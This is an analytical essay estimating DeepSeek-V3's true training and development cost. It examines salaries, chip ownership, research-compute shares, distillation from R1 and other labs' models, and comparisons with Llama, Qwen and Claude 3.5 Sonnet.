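In the English extracts that The Low Down published, Liang says that high-quality labelled data costs as much in China as in America, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers were working on labelling. This would be a large hidden cost for a model trained in 2026. But he adds that Chinese developers had been doing such work for only about half a year. V3 came out well before they started, so DeepSeek probably spent much less on expert labelling for it. The transcript gives no basis for estimating the separate cost of collecting and filtering V3's 14.8 trillion tokens.

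The $5.6 million leaves out salaries. The V3 report lists 139 technical authors, and Lambert thought that a team of this size could easily cost more than $10 million a year. That is about $72,000 per person, which looks low beside the offers Patel and colleagues describe. They put DeepSeek's staff at about 150 and say it allegedly offered promising candidates more than $1.3 million.

Company accounts provide firmer evidence, though for companies other than DeepSeek. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese AI developers, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and had to publish detailed finances. According to Epoch AI's analysis of these documents, MiniMax spent $48 million on staff and $142 million on compute for research and development in the first nine months of 2025. Z.ai spent $72 million on staff and $183 million on research compute in the first half of the year. Staff costs, which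 include payment in shares, were therefore 25 and 28 percent of the two items combined, a little below the 29 to 49 percent of total cost that Cottier and colleagues estimated for four earlier models.

Even someone with DeepSeek's payroll would have to decide how much of it to charge to V3. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, a commentary on the leaked minutes, DeepSeek tries to keep assigned tasks to no more than half of its employees' time and leaves the rest for research they choose themselves, as far as the available compute allows. If DeepSeek already worked this way in 2024, one accountant could reasonably charge V3 twice as much in salaries as another, depending on whether they counted the self-chosen research.

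### Renting or owning the chips

DeepSeek priced V3 as if it had rented the chips, but it very probably used its own. Its technical report refers to "our own cluster", Patel and colleagues say it mostly runs its own data centres, and Liang says in the transcript that it built all its clusters itself. Its parent, a hedge fund, had also built its own cluster, on a larger scale. 暗涌Waves' *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) reports that the fund invested 1 billion yuan, roughly $150 million, in its Firefly II computer, which had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips.

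Owning the chips doesn't necessarily mean that V3's final run cost DeepSeek much more than $5.6 million. Lambert gives a market price of $30,000 for an H100. If the H800 cost about the same, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips cost about $61 million, before servers and network equipment. Liang says in the transcript that Nvidia chips lose their value over about five years. Spread evenly over five years, $30,000 is 68 cents an hour, so V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours used up about $1.9 million of the chips' value. If the chips stood idle half the time, each useful hour would cost twice as much, which is still less than the $2 rental price behind the $5.6 million figure. A rental price also has to cover the servers, the network, the building and the provider's profit.

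The rental price of a chip normally covers electricity too, so adding electricity to a total based on rental prices would count it twice. Lambert puts electricity at more than $10 million a year for clusters of over 10,000 chips, or roughly $1,000 per chip. V3's final run took the equivalent of 318 chips working for a year, so its electricity cost perhaps $300,000.

A price of $2 an hour is reasonable for the use of the chips, and may even be generous. But the rental figure doesn't show how much money a developer needs at the start. A company that buys its cluster must spend tens of millions of dollars before it trains anything, and it recovers that money only if it keeps using the chips afterwards.

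### The $1.6 billion estimate

At the end of January 2025, Patel and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known alternative to DeepSeek's figure. They believed that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, which include the H100, the H800 and the much slower H20. They estimated the total spent on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Some news outlets treated this as a correction of the V3 table. TechSpot, for instance, compared DeepSeek's $5.576 million with "true costs" of $1.6 billion.

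Outsiders can't reconstruct the estimate. Patel and colleagues name no source for the number of chips, and they refer readers for details to their Accelerator Model, which SemiAnalysis sells. They say they are "confident" only that DeepSeek's spending on hardware over its history was well above $500 million.

The German technology site heise broke the fleet down into 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s, and said that the $1.6 billion covered servers for all 60,000. Patel and colleagues describe at least some of the H20s as still on order, so part of the fleet may not have been in place when DeepSeek trained V3. They also say that DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, and that the two companies used them for trading, answering users' requests, training and research.

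The $1.6 billion, even if accurate, is the price of equipment that lasts for years and serves many purposes, so it is not the cost of V3. Running all year, 50,000 chips provide 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's final run used 0.6 percent of that. Patel and colleagues themselves presented the amount as the company's total spending on servers, and they argued that V3's final run is a small part of the cost. Lambert's guess that DeepSeek cost about $500 million a year to run also describes the whole company, and he based it partly on outside estimates of the fleet.

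Later evidence points to a smaller fleet. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to about 20,000 "H" chips. He says most of it arrived in the previous month or two and that the company had relatively little the year before. Zhang reported the same number in *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, based on minutes seen by Yicai, a Chinese business news service.

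The SemiAnalysis estimate counts chips, so it has to be converted to equivalents before it can be compared with Liang's figure. An H20 does about 15 percent as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100. On that basis, the 50,000 Hopper chips in the estimate equal about 24,500 H100s. If most of Liang's 20,000 equivalents had only just arrived, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 before the spring of 2026, less than half of what SemiAnalysis had estimated more than a year earlier. Liang may have left out chips that belonged to High-Flyer, and he had a reason to stress scarcity to people whose money he planned to spend on chips. Still, if the transcript is genuine, the estimate of 50,000 was probably far too high as a measure of what DeepSeek could use.

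Geopolitechs' *An Informative Closed-Door Discussion on DeepSeek* had given a much lower estimate from the start, of about 10,000 A100s and possibly 3,000 H800s. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H800 in 16-bit arithmetic, so this fleet is equivalent to about 6,000 H800s, which fits the transcript better. The same discussion held that DeepSeek had bought no chips in breach of export rules. In the transcript, Liang says his company can buy some "non-compliant" chips, though he was speaking in 2026.

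Even the smaller fleet could have supplied the equivalent of 54 million H800-hours in a year, 19 times what V3's final run used. That is much more than all of Lambert's experiments would have needed, so neither estimate of the number of chips is enough to work out what V3 cost to develop.

### How much of research spending goes to final runs?

A better approach is to work out how much of a company's research compute, meaning all the computation it uses for research and development, went into finished models, using companies that have disclosed the total. Denain and Wu (2026) did this for MiniMax and Z.ai in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* and compared the results with Epoch AI's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

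Denain and Wu took total spending from the companies' listing documents. To estimate the cost of the final runs, they took the training compute of each released model, as recorded or estimated in Epoch AI's database, and converted it into dollars using the same formula as for V3, which relates FLOP, chip speed, utilisation and price. They assumed H800 chips, a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour, and a utilisation of 15 to 35 percent for pre-training. Because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it, they matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later. They repeated the calculation 50,000 times with values drawn at random from their ranges, to see how much the uncertainty in their assumptions affected the result.

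The last column of this table illustrates what V3's research compute, including the final run, would have cost if DeepSeek's $5.576 million had been the same share of the total.

| Company and period of spending | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | V3's total at the same share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $58 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $45 million |
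| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $25 million |

All three companies spent at least three quarters of their research compute money on something other than the final training runs of released models. This is the study's most secure result, because the pattern holds across companies of very different sizes in two countries. The individual percentages are much less certain.

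MiniMax's share depends heavily on one model, a video generator called Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost between $5 million and $51 million to train, with a middle value of $18 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Denain and Wu call this a lower bound because they could remove Hailuo's training from the final runs but not its research from the total. The total may also be too low. Epoch AI's separate breakdown puts MiniMax's research compute at $142 million for just the first nine months of 2025, almost the same amount that Denain and Wu give for twelve months. Unless MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024, one of the two periods is wrong. If Denain and Wu's figure actually covers only nine months, the true twelve-month total was higher and MiniMax's share was lower.

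Z.ai's total covers payments to outside computing providers but omits research on the company's own machines, so its true share may also be below 12.3 percent. The OpenAI figure does not come from a filing.

The estimated share of spending that went to final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai depends on the assumed chip utilisation. On the same 16-bit basis, V3's chips ran at 35 percent of their peak, the top of the range that Denain and Wu used for pre-training. If MiniMax and Z.ai trained as efficiently as DeepSeek, their pre-training cost about a third less than the middle of that range implies, and the final runs were a smaller share of spending. For reinforcement learning, the study gives a utilisation range of 5 to 20 percent in its main text and 1 to 10 percent in its appendix. DeepSeek's disclosure about R1-Zero supports the lower range, since that model's chips ran at only about 2 to 3 percent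 of their 16-bit peak. Lower utilisation makes the same training more expensive, which would raise the final runs' share.

These percentages are all shares of spending. The final runs would make up a larger share of total FLOP, because a dollar spent on research usually buys less arithmetic than a dollar spent on final training. Chips used for experiments are idle more of the time, since jobs fail and researchers stop to find errors.

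Other estimates put the final run's share somewhat higher. Lambert's multiple implies 20 to 33 percent. Cunningham wrote in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (2026) that the final run may be one-fifth or less of a programme's total compute. He was discussing a much larger 2026 model, and the same proportion would imply a total compute cost of at least $28 million for V3. Neither of them used financial accounts, but both were estimating the cost of developing one model, while Denain and Wu's totals include everything a company investigated in the period.

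That difference is the main reason to treat the range of $25 million to $58 million with caution. A company's research budget also pays for failed projects, other products, such as MiniMax's video models, and models that will come out a year or more later. When spending grows quickly, the company can easily spend more on the next generation than on the current one. DeepSeek had also paid for some of V3's most important methods while developing V2, and V3 became the basis for R1 within weeks. A share calculated for a whole company over twelve months can't divide such costs between models. Even apart from this problem, the estimate is very uncertain, since MiniMax's range without Hailuo would put V3 anywhere between $24 million and $87 million.

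The illustrative range excludes salaries. If DeepSeek spent as much on staff, relative to research compute, as MiniMax and Z.ai did, including staff costs would raise the range to about $33 million to $81 million. That is roughly 6 to 15 times the $5.6 million in DeepSeek's table, but at most about a twentieth of the $1.6 billion that some readers took to be the real cost.

Three companies are a small sample, and Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would add to it. Epoch AI's existing figures for Anthropic, which come from press reports, put its spending on training models at $4.1 billion in 2025, out of $9.7 billion in total expenses. The $4.1 billion is comparable to the research compute in the table, but it doesn't separate out final runs. Calculating the share that went to final runs also requires the training compute of each model. Outsiders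 can estimate this fairly well for MiniMax and Z.ai, which publish most of their models, but Anthropic keeps its models' parameters private.

### When one run is the right thing to count

The cost of the final run is close to what a team would need to spend to repeat a known method. Denain and Wu list several ways competitors learn what works: developers publish papers, rumours spread, and rivals study a model's behaviour or train on its outputs. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough. Lambert expected many teams to reproduce OpenAI's first reasoning model at a tenth of the cost.

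If followers can skip so much research, final runs should take up a larger share of their budgets than of a leading company's budget. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu conclude that three cases are too few to tell. Lambert thought it would be a few years before others could train a model as good as V3 for about $5.5 million. Until then, they would need to hire expensive people to rebuild the method.

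The final run is also the right basis for comparing how well two models perform for the compute used to train them. Failed experiments add nothing to a finished model's training. Including them would mix up a method's efficiency with the difficulty of finding it, and a laboratory that found an excellent method after a long search would look less efficient than one that settled early for a mediocre one. FLOP are a better measure than dollars here because they don't depend on chip prices.

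The $5.6 million figure is badly misleading for a company thinking of entering the field. The 2023 article about High-Flyer put the cost of starting on large models at 50 million yuan and the cost of a single training run at about 10 million. Liang makes a similar distinction about the largest American models in the leaked transcript. He says that training one would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, not counting research. He adds that DeepSeek could force such a run through but couldn't do enough research beforehand.

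Comparing the cost of one run with a company's budget is also misleading. OpenAI's research compute in 2024 cost about 900 times as much as V3's final run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's final runs alone cost about $480 million, or 86 times as much as V3's, and that sum covers several models. Comparing V3's final run with all of OpenAI's research compute, instead of only its final runs, therefore makes the gap about ten times larger.

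## How much did the cheap models depend on other models?

Even a complete account of one company's spending can leave out computation that its model needed. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a developer obtain an ability without repeating the work that first produced it. DeepSeek distilled from another of its own models when it made V3. American companies and officials accuse it of also distilling from American companies' models.

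### How distillation hides compute

R1-Zero needed 101,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning to find working answers to problems by trial and error. Once one model (the teacher) can solve such problems, another (the student) can learn from its good answers and skip most of that search.

DeepSeek showed how well this works by training small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family on about 800,000 examples from R1's development. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the small models' scores and puts the examples at about 4 billion tokens in total. The last row of this table adds V3's results from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. AIME and MATH are sets of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of difficult science questions.

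| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |
| V3 | 37 billion | 39.2% | 90.2% | 59.1% |

The student with 14 billion parameters equalled V3 on GPQA and beat it on both mathematics tests, though it writes much longer answers. One pass through the 4 billion tokens takes about 3.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the rule of six. At the speed of V3's chips, that would take 272 GPU-hours and cost about $540 at $2 per GPU-hour. A developer who counted only this last step could announce a model better than V3 at mathematics for $540. That figure would be correct for the last step but would leave out Alibaba's pre-training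 of Qwen, DeepSeek's pre-training of V3 Base and the reinforcement learning that produced R1.

A developer that trained the teacher model itself has paid for the teacher's training compute but recorded it under another model. If a rival trained the teacher, the rival paid, so the developer's own accounts can be complete and still greatly understate what the result required.

### What V3 learned from R1

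DeepSeek openly described the transfer from R1 to V3. For mathematics, programming contests and logic puzzles, it produced V3's post-training examples using an internal model from the R1 series. That model's answers were accurate but too long and badly formatted, so DeepSeek didn't use them as they were. It trained an expert model for each subject on a mixture of ordinary answers and R1's answers, and used reinforcement learning to combine the strengths of both. The expert models then generated candidate answers, and DeepSeek kept only the good ones for V3. For other tasks, such as creative writing, DeepSeek generated the answers with an earlier model, V2.5, and people checked them.

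DeepSeek measured the effect by training V2.5 with and without the examples derived from R1. The examples raised the model's score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 74.6 to 83.2 percent, and on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, from 31.1 to 37.4 percent. The mathematics answers also became about twice as long, so part of the gain comes from extra computation each time someone uses the model.

V3 scored 15.5 points higher than V2.5 on the same mathematics test and 11.3 points higher on the programming test. If the R1 examples helped V3 as much as they helped V2.5, they account for slightly more than half of each improvement. This estimate is rough, because DeepSeek published no such ablation for V3 and a stronger model may gain more or less. But DeepSeek also credits distillation for V3's lead on mathematics and on programming contests, which were among its most impressive results.

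The $5.576 million doesn't include training the R1 teacher. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, use V3 as their main example of the "distillation loophole". They are concerned with laws that apply only above a certain amount of compute, such as the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Under a narrow rule, a developer could train a powerful teacher, train a cheaper student on its outputs, and report only the student's compute. Casper and colleagues found that guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, permits this, while draft guidelines from the European Commission count the teacher. They propose counting everything the developer spends on the way to the final system.

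V3 is a weak example of this loophole. Casper and colleagues wrote that leaving out R1 made the project look "far less costly than it was in actuality". But the table already includes the cost of pre-training V3 Base. If the internal teacher also started from V3 Base, and its added training cost as much as R1's ($294,000), including it would raise V3's total by only about 5 percent. The experiments behind R1 probably cost much more, but they count as research compute, which the table excludes.

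Their proposal also does less to expose dependence on a rival's model. A developer that buys a rival's outputs pays only for its queries. At the $60 per million tokens that OpenAI charged for o1, 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000. Even if an accountant added that amount to the developer's total, the total would still leave out what OpenAI had spent on training o1.

### Accusations of copying American models

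OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly distilling its models soon after DeepSeek became famous. The Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek: A New Player in the Global AI Race* also cites researchers at the security company Wallarm, who tricked DeepSeek's service into revealing its hidden instructions and thought the result pointed to knowledge transferred from OpenAI's models. This indirect evidence is weak, because a model can pick up traces of ChatGPT from ordinary web pages.

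DeepSeek offers much the same explanation in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*. It says some web pages in V3 Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 Base may have learned from them indirectly. It denies intentionally adding synthetic data from OpenAI during the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training, and says all the text in that phase came from web crawling. Outsiders can't check this without the training data. Any developer that trains on recent web text gets some of the same benefit.

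More specific accusations followed in February 2026. According to Just Security, a website on national security law, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek's employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. MiniMax held at least 10 million of those, by the count that Epoch AI cites, so DeepSeek held a minority.

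Just Security took these disclosures as proof that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone". That may be true of some models, but the numbers come from Anthropic's own investigation. V3 was also more than a year old by the time of the disclosures, and a total without dates can't show what was used to train it.

Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House took up the complaint in April. According to a State Department cable quoted by GMA Network, distillation produces models that seem comparable to the original on selected benchmarks but lack its full performance.

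The most direct criticism of V3's $5.6 million figure is in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, a joint advisory that the NSA, CISA and FBI published in September 2026. The agencies call the figure "misleading" because it excludes the true cost of data obtained through distillation. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They describe resellers that disguise where requests come from, subscriptions shared among teams of developers, and automatic switching to another route when a provider blocks one.

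The advisory names twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train "R1 and V3" between late 2024 and mid-2025. Eight of them, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so they can't have contributed to the original versions. DeepSeek updated both models during 2025, and the agencies may mean those updates. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came out early enough that they could have been used for the originals, but the agencies give no number of accounts, exchanges or tokens for DeepSeek, and nothing that ties either GPT model to the training run in the V3 table.

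None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the allegations "groundless".

The next accusation concerned much newer models. On 28 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI's Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China's AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026), a Reuters story, named the models as DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash 1017 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Thai news site RYT9 noted that OpenAI and the two Chinese companies had not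 commented by the following day. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the claims rested largely on anonymous sources, and no public technical evidence confirmed them.

OpenAI had released Astra in early September, about six weeks before DeepSeek's model appeared. That is enough time to collect outputs and use them in post-training, but V3's pre-training alone took longer than that. If the report is right, it probably describes a late improvement to a model that DeepSeek had already pre-trained. It has no bearing on V3, which came out almost two years earlier.

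Without a provider's records, outsiders can look for copying by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse, then guessing from the similarities which models learned from which. Epoch AI says such comparisons could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. But it is unsure how much weight to give them, and mentions similar suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data.

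### How much could distillation explain?

The scores of V3 Base are the best evidence on this question because DeepSeek measured them before post-training, so the R1 examples can't have affected them. In DeepSeek's tests, V3 Base scored 61.6 percent on MATH and 65.2 percent on the programming test HumanEval. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses 11 times as many parameters for each token, scored 49.0 percent and 54.9 percent on the same tests.

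Stray chatbot answers in the pre-training text could have helped with tests like these. They are much less likely to have helped with the Pile, a collection of text that researchers assembled in 2020, before ChatGPT existed. DeepSeek measured how many bits each model needed to encode a byte of that text; fewer bits mean better prediction. V3 Base needed 0.548 and Llama 0.542. V3 Base therefore predicted mostly human text almost as well as Llama, with much less arithmetic per token, and that is hard to attribute to copied answers.

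Distillation therefore probably explains a good part of V3's scores in mathematics and programming after post-training, but little of the low cost of its pre-training. Post-training accounts for only $10,000 of the $5.576 million. If DeepSeek had secretly used OpenAI's outputs in post-training, the GPU-hours for pre-training would be the same, but DeepSeek's methods would deserve less credit for the finished model's performance, and the comparison with GPT-4o would therefore show less.

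Some analysts think Chinese developers' efficiency has other causes. Brendan Burke of the research firm Futurum Group told Osmonbekov that export controls had left Chinese laboratories short of chips, so they had found ways to cut the calculations in attention by a factor of ten. He said American laboratories had at first just used more compute.

Burke's explanation fits V3's training less well than it fits models that process long texts. DeepSeek pre-trained V3 on texts of about 4,000 tokens, where comparing tokens with one another took at most about 11 percent of the arithmetic, so removing that work would have saved little. The mixture of experts, the 8-bit arithmetic and the careful scheduling of traffic between chips matter much more for V3's cost. The scheduling still supports Burke's broader point about scarcity, because DeepSeek designed some of it around the limits of the H800.

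Osmonbekov also quotes Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, who says that some Chinese models handle about 75 percent of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. He is comparing what customers pay to use the models, which depends on profit margins and is weak evidence of what they cost to train.

### Can copying make up for a lack of compute?

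Epoch AI asks whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can keep up with them by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on their models' outputs. Each of these closes the gap only if it helps that developer more than it helps the leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that poorer developers invent faster. Scarcity may push them towards riskier and more efficient ideas, but testing ideas takes compute, and the leading companies can also pay more for researchers. Developers do copy methods quickly. A small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with perhaps half the compute. But the leading companies can copy too, especially from developers who publish their models.

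That leaves distillation, which Epoch AI considers the most promising of the three, though its evidence is patchy. Judging by the Qwen student models, distillation cuts the pre-training compute needed for a given GPQA score several-fold and for a given MATH score at least a hundredfold. Savings across a wide range of tasks are probably smaller. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its method. People preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time, although GPT-5 mini does clearly worse on some other tests.

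The amount of data doesn't seem to be an obstacle. If each of MiniMax's alleged exchanges with Claude contained 10,000 tokens, the company would have collected about 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used for the Qwen students. But small students lose some of the teacher's abilities, and a student can do well on popular benchmarks while remaining weak elsewhere. Developers still need their own large-scale reinforcement learning to build broad reasoning skills.

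Epoch AI concludes, with little confidence, that distillation shrinks a tenfold gap in companies' total compute severalfold but probably doesn't close it. R1 fits this conclusion poorly. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much, yet DeepSeek reported similar performance for the two models. However, the o1 figure is speculative, and the comparison covers only training, while companies' total compute also includes experiments and serving users.

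The saving also depends on continued access to the teacher. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) describes a combination of model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement meant to stop others from extracting abilities from the company's models. Epoch AI notes that leading developers could also reserve their strongest models for themselves or for selected customers. A follower that had relied on those models would then need more compute to reach the same performance, even if its own methods were as good as before.

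## Cheaper than which models?

DeepSeek published the cost of V3's final training run, but calling that cost low means comparing it with the cost of another model. When V3 came out, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had disclosed what it cost to train V3's most important rivals, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were the closed models in DeepSeek's performance tests.

### Costs known only from remarks

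The figure most often used in place of the missing costs was $100 million, which came from a remark about an older model. At an MIT event in April 2023, someone asked Sam Altman whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train. He said it had cost more and, according to TechSpot's *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, did not elaborate. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, wrote that Altman had "vaguely pegged" the cost and that companies like OpenAI and Google don't disclose their precise training costs.

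Altman's answer gives only a lower limit on GPT-4's cost. GPT-4 also came out 21 months before V3, and the cost of reaching a given performance falls quickly. Writers who compare V3's cost with $100 million usually compare its performance with that of GPT-4o, but the $100 million figure is for GPT-4, the earlier model.

Academic surveys have turned Altman's remark into firmer numbers. *LLMs4All* (2025) puts the cost of GPT-4 at $50 million to $100 million, although Altman said $100 million was too low. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) gives approximately $100 million for GPT-4o, a figure OpenAI has never confirmed. Using the same cost for V3 throughout, V3 looks 9 times cheaper than a $50 million model and 18 times cheaper than a $100 million one. The factor is 7 if the comparison uses Cottier and colleagues' estimate that GPT-4 used up $40 million of hardware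 and electricity, and 143 if it uses the $800 million that the same hardware cost to buy.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

Meta is the main exception to this secrecy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the size of its largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, and the amount of training text. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole Llama 3.1 family, reports that training the 405B model took 30.84 million GPU-hours on H100s. H100s do arithmetic at the same speed as DeepSeek's H800s, so the hours are comparable.

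The rule of six gives the training compute:

6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta states the same total, which is 11.5 times the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of V3's pre-training. Meta's GPU-hours are 11.1 times the 2.788 million in DeepSeek's table.

The two factors agree, so the chips must have worked at about the same speed. Dividing Meta's compute by its GPU-hours gives 341 trillion FLOP per second per chip, compared with 343 trillion in V3's pre-training. Andrej Karpathy was therefore right that V3 took about 11 times less compute.

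Llama uses 10.9 times as many parameters for each token as DeepSeek-V3 (405 billion against 37 billion), and Meta trained it on 1.05 times as many tokens. Multiplying the two gives 11.5 times as much compute, so almost all of DeepSeek-V3's saving came from doing less arithmetic per token.

Meta trained Llama with 16-bit numbers and reports a utilisation of 38 to 43 percent. Even with 8-bit numbers, DeepSeek's chips did no more arithmetic per hour than Meta's, because of the traffic between experts. V3's design needed fewer operations than Llama's, and the 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling mostly kept that saving from being lost in extra chip time.

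Meta's inputs need the same checks as DeepSeek's. As with V3, outsiders can count the parameters but not the tokens, so the speed test is useful here too. Meta reports about 400 trillion FLOP per second per chip for its main configuration of 16,384 chips. At that speed, 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take 26.3 million GPU-hours, 4.5 million fewer than the model card lists. Meta describes the card's figure as the total GPU time required for training, so the difference may include later training stages and time lost to interruptions. Meta lists more than 400 interruptions, from causes such as faulty chips and software bugs. Dividing 26.3 million, instead of the card's figure, by V3's pre-training hours gives a factor of 9.9, so the comparison can be no more precise than "about 10 to 12 times".

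At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 an hour, Llama's training would have cost $62 million. That is many times V3's cost but far below the billions in the popular version of the claim.

### Why Llama was an easy baseline

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so it uses all its parameters for every token. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* says that Meta chose this design over a mixture of experts to make training as stable as possible. Meta's experiments with small models suggested that the best dense model for its compute budget would have 402 billion parameters and train on 16.55 trillion tokens, which is very close to what it built. But a mixture of experts was a known way to save compute, and public models, including DeepSeek's own V2, already used it. V3's advantage over Llama therefore includes a saving that was already available to other developers.

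Other models with published sizes make V3's advantage look quite different. Each compute figure below comes from the rule of six.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to V3 | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 11.5 | 30.84 million |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 18 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 | – |
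| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 | 7.0 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1 | 2.79 million |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | about 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.7 | 2.38 million |

Epoch AI compared V3 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama. V3 clearly outperforms that model, so its saving over Meta's methods must be more than twofold, though this comparison can't show how much more. A comparison with Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B supports a similar conclusion. Qwen2.5 72B took 2.4 times V3's compute, and V3's base model beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's tests.

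Even the smaller Llama is somewhat easy to beat on training compute. Meta says it trained its smaller models for much longer than would be best for training compute alone, because a small model trained for longer performs better for what it costs to run. Comparing only training compute counts the extra training but leaves out this benefit.

The last row covers Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released with a changed design in April 2025, little more than three months after V3. Meta describes it as having 17 billion active parameters and 128 experts. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives its training text as about 22 trillion tokens. The model card, reproduced as Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, lists 2.38 million GPU-hours for pre-training, fewer than V3 needed and about a thirteenth of what Llama 3.1 405B needed.

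Maverick's GPU-hours call for the same caution as V3's because they exclude the training of Behemoth, a much larger model that Meta built as a teacher for the Llama 4 models. Meta's engineers had also had time to read DeepSeek's technical report. Without matched test scores, the hours don't establish whose methods were better. But they do suggest that much of the gap in training hours between V3 and Llama 3.1 405B came from Meta's choice in 2024 to build a dense model rather than a mixture of experts.

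### Was V3 simply on trend?

Against the closed American models, the most detailed argument came from Amodei, whose January 2025 essay gave a rough cost for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison remarked that he had not seen this detail shared anywhere before, so the public had previously been unable to calculate even an approximate ratio. Amodei's argument that V3 was an ordinary step has four parts:

1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train.
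2. The cost of reaching a given performance falls by a factor of about 4 a year, so by early 2025 a model as good as Sonnet should have cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 is worse than Sonnet by a factor of about 2 on the scaling curve, which relates spending on training to performance. In other words, a developer using the same methods could produce a model as weak as V3 for half the money.
4. Multiplying 4 by 2 gives 8, so V3 would be on trend if it had cost 8 times less than the American models.

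He concluded that V3 was on trend at best and probably not even that, since its real saving over Sonnet was smaller.

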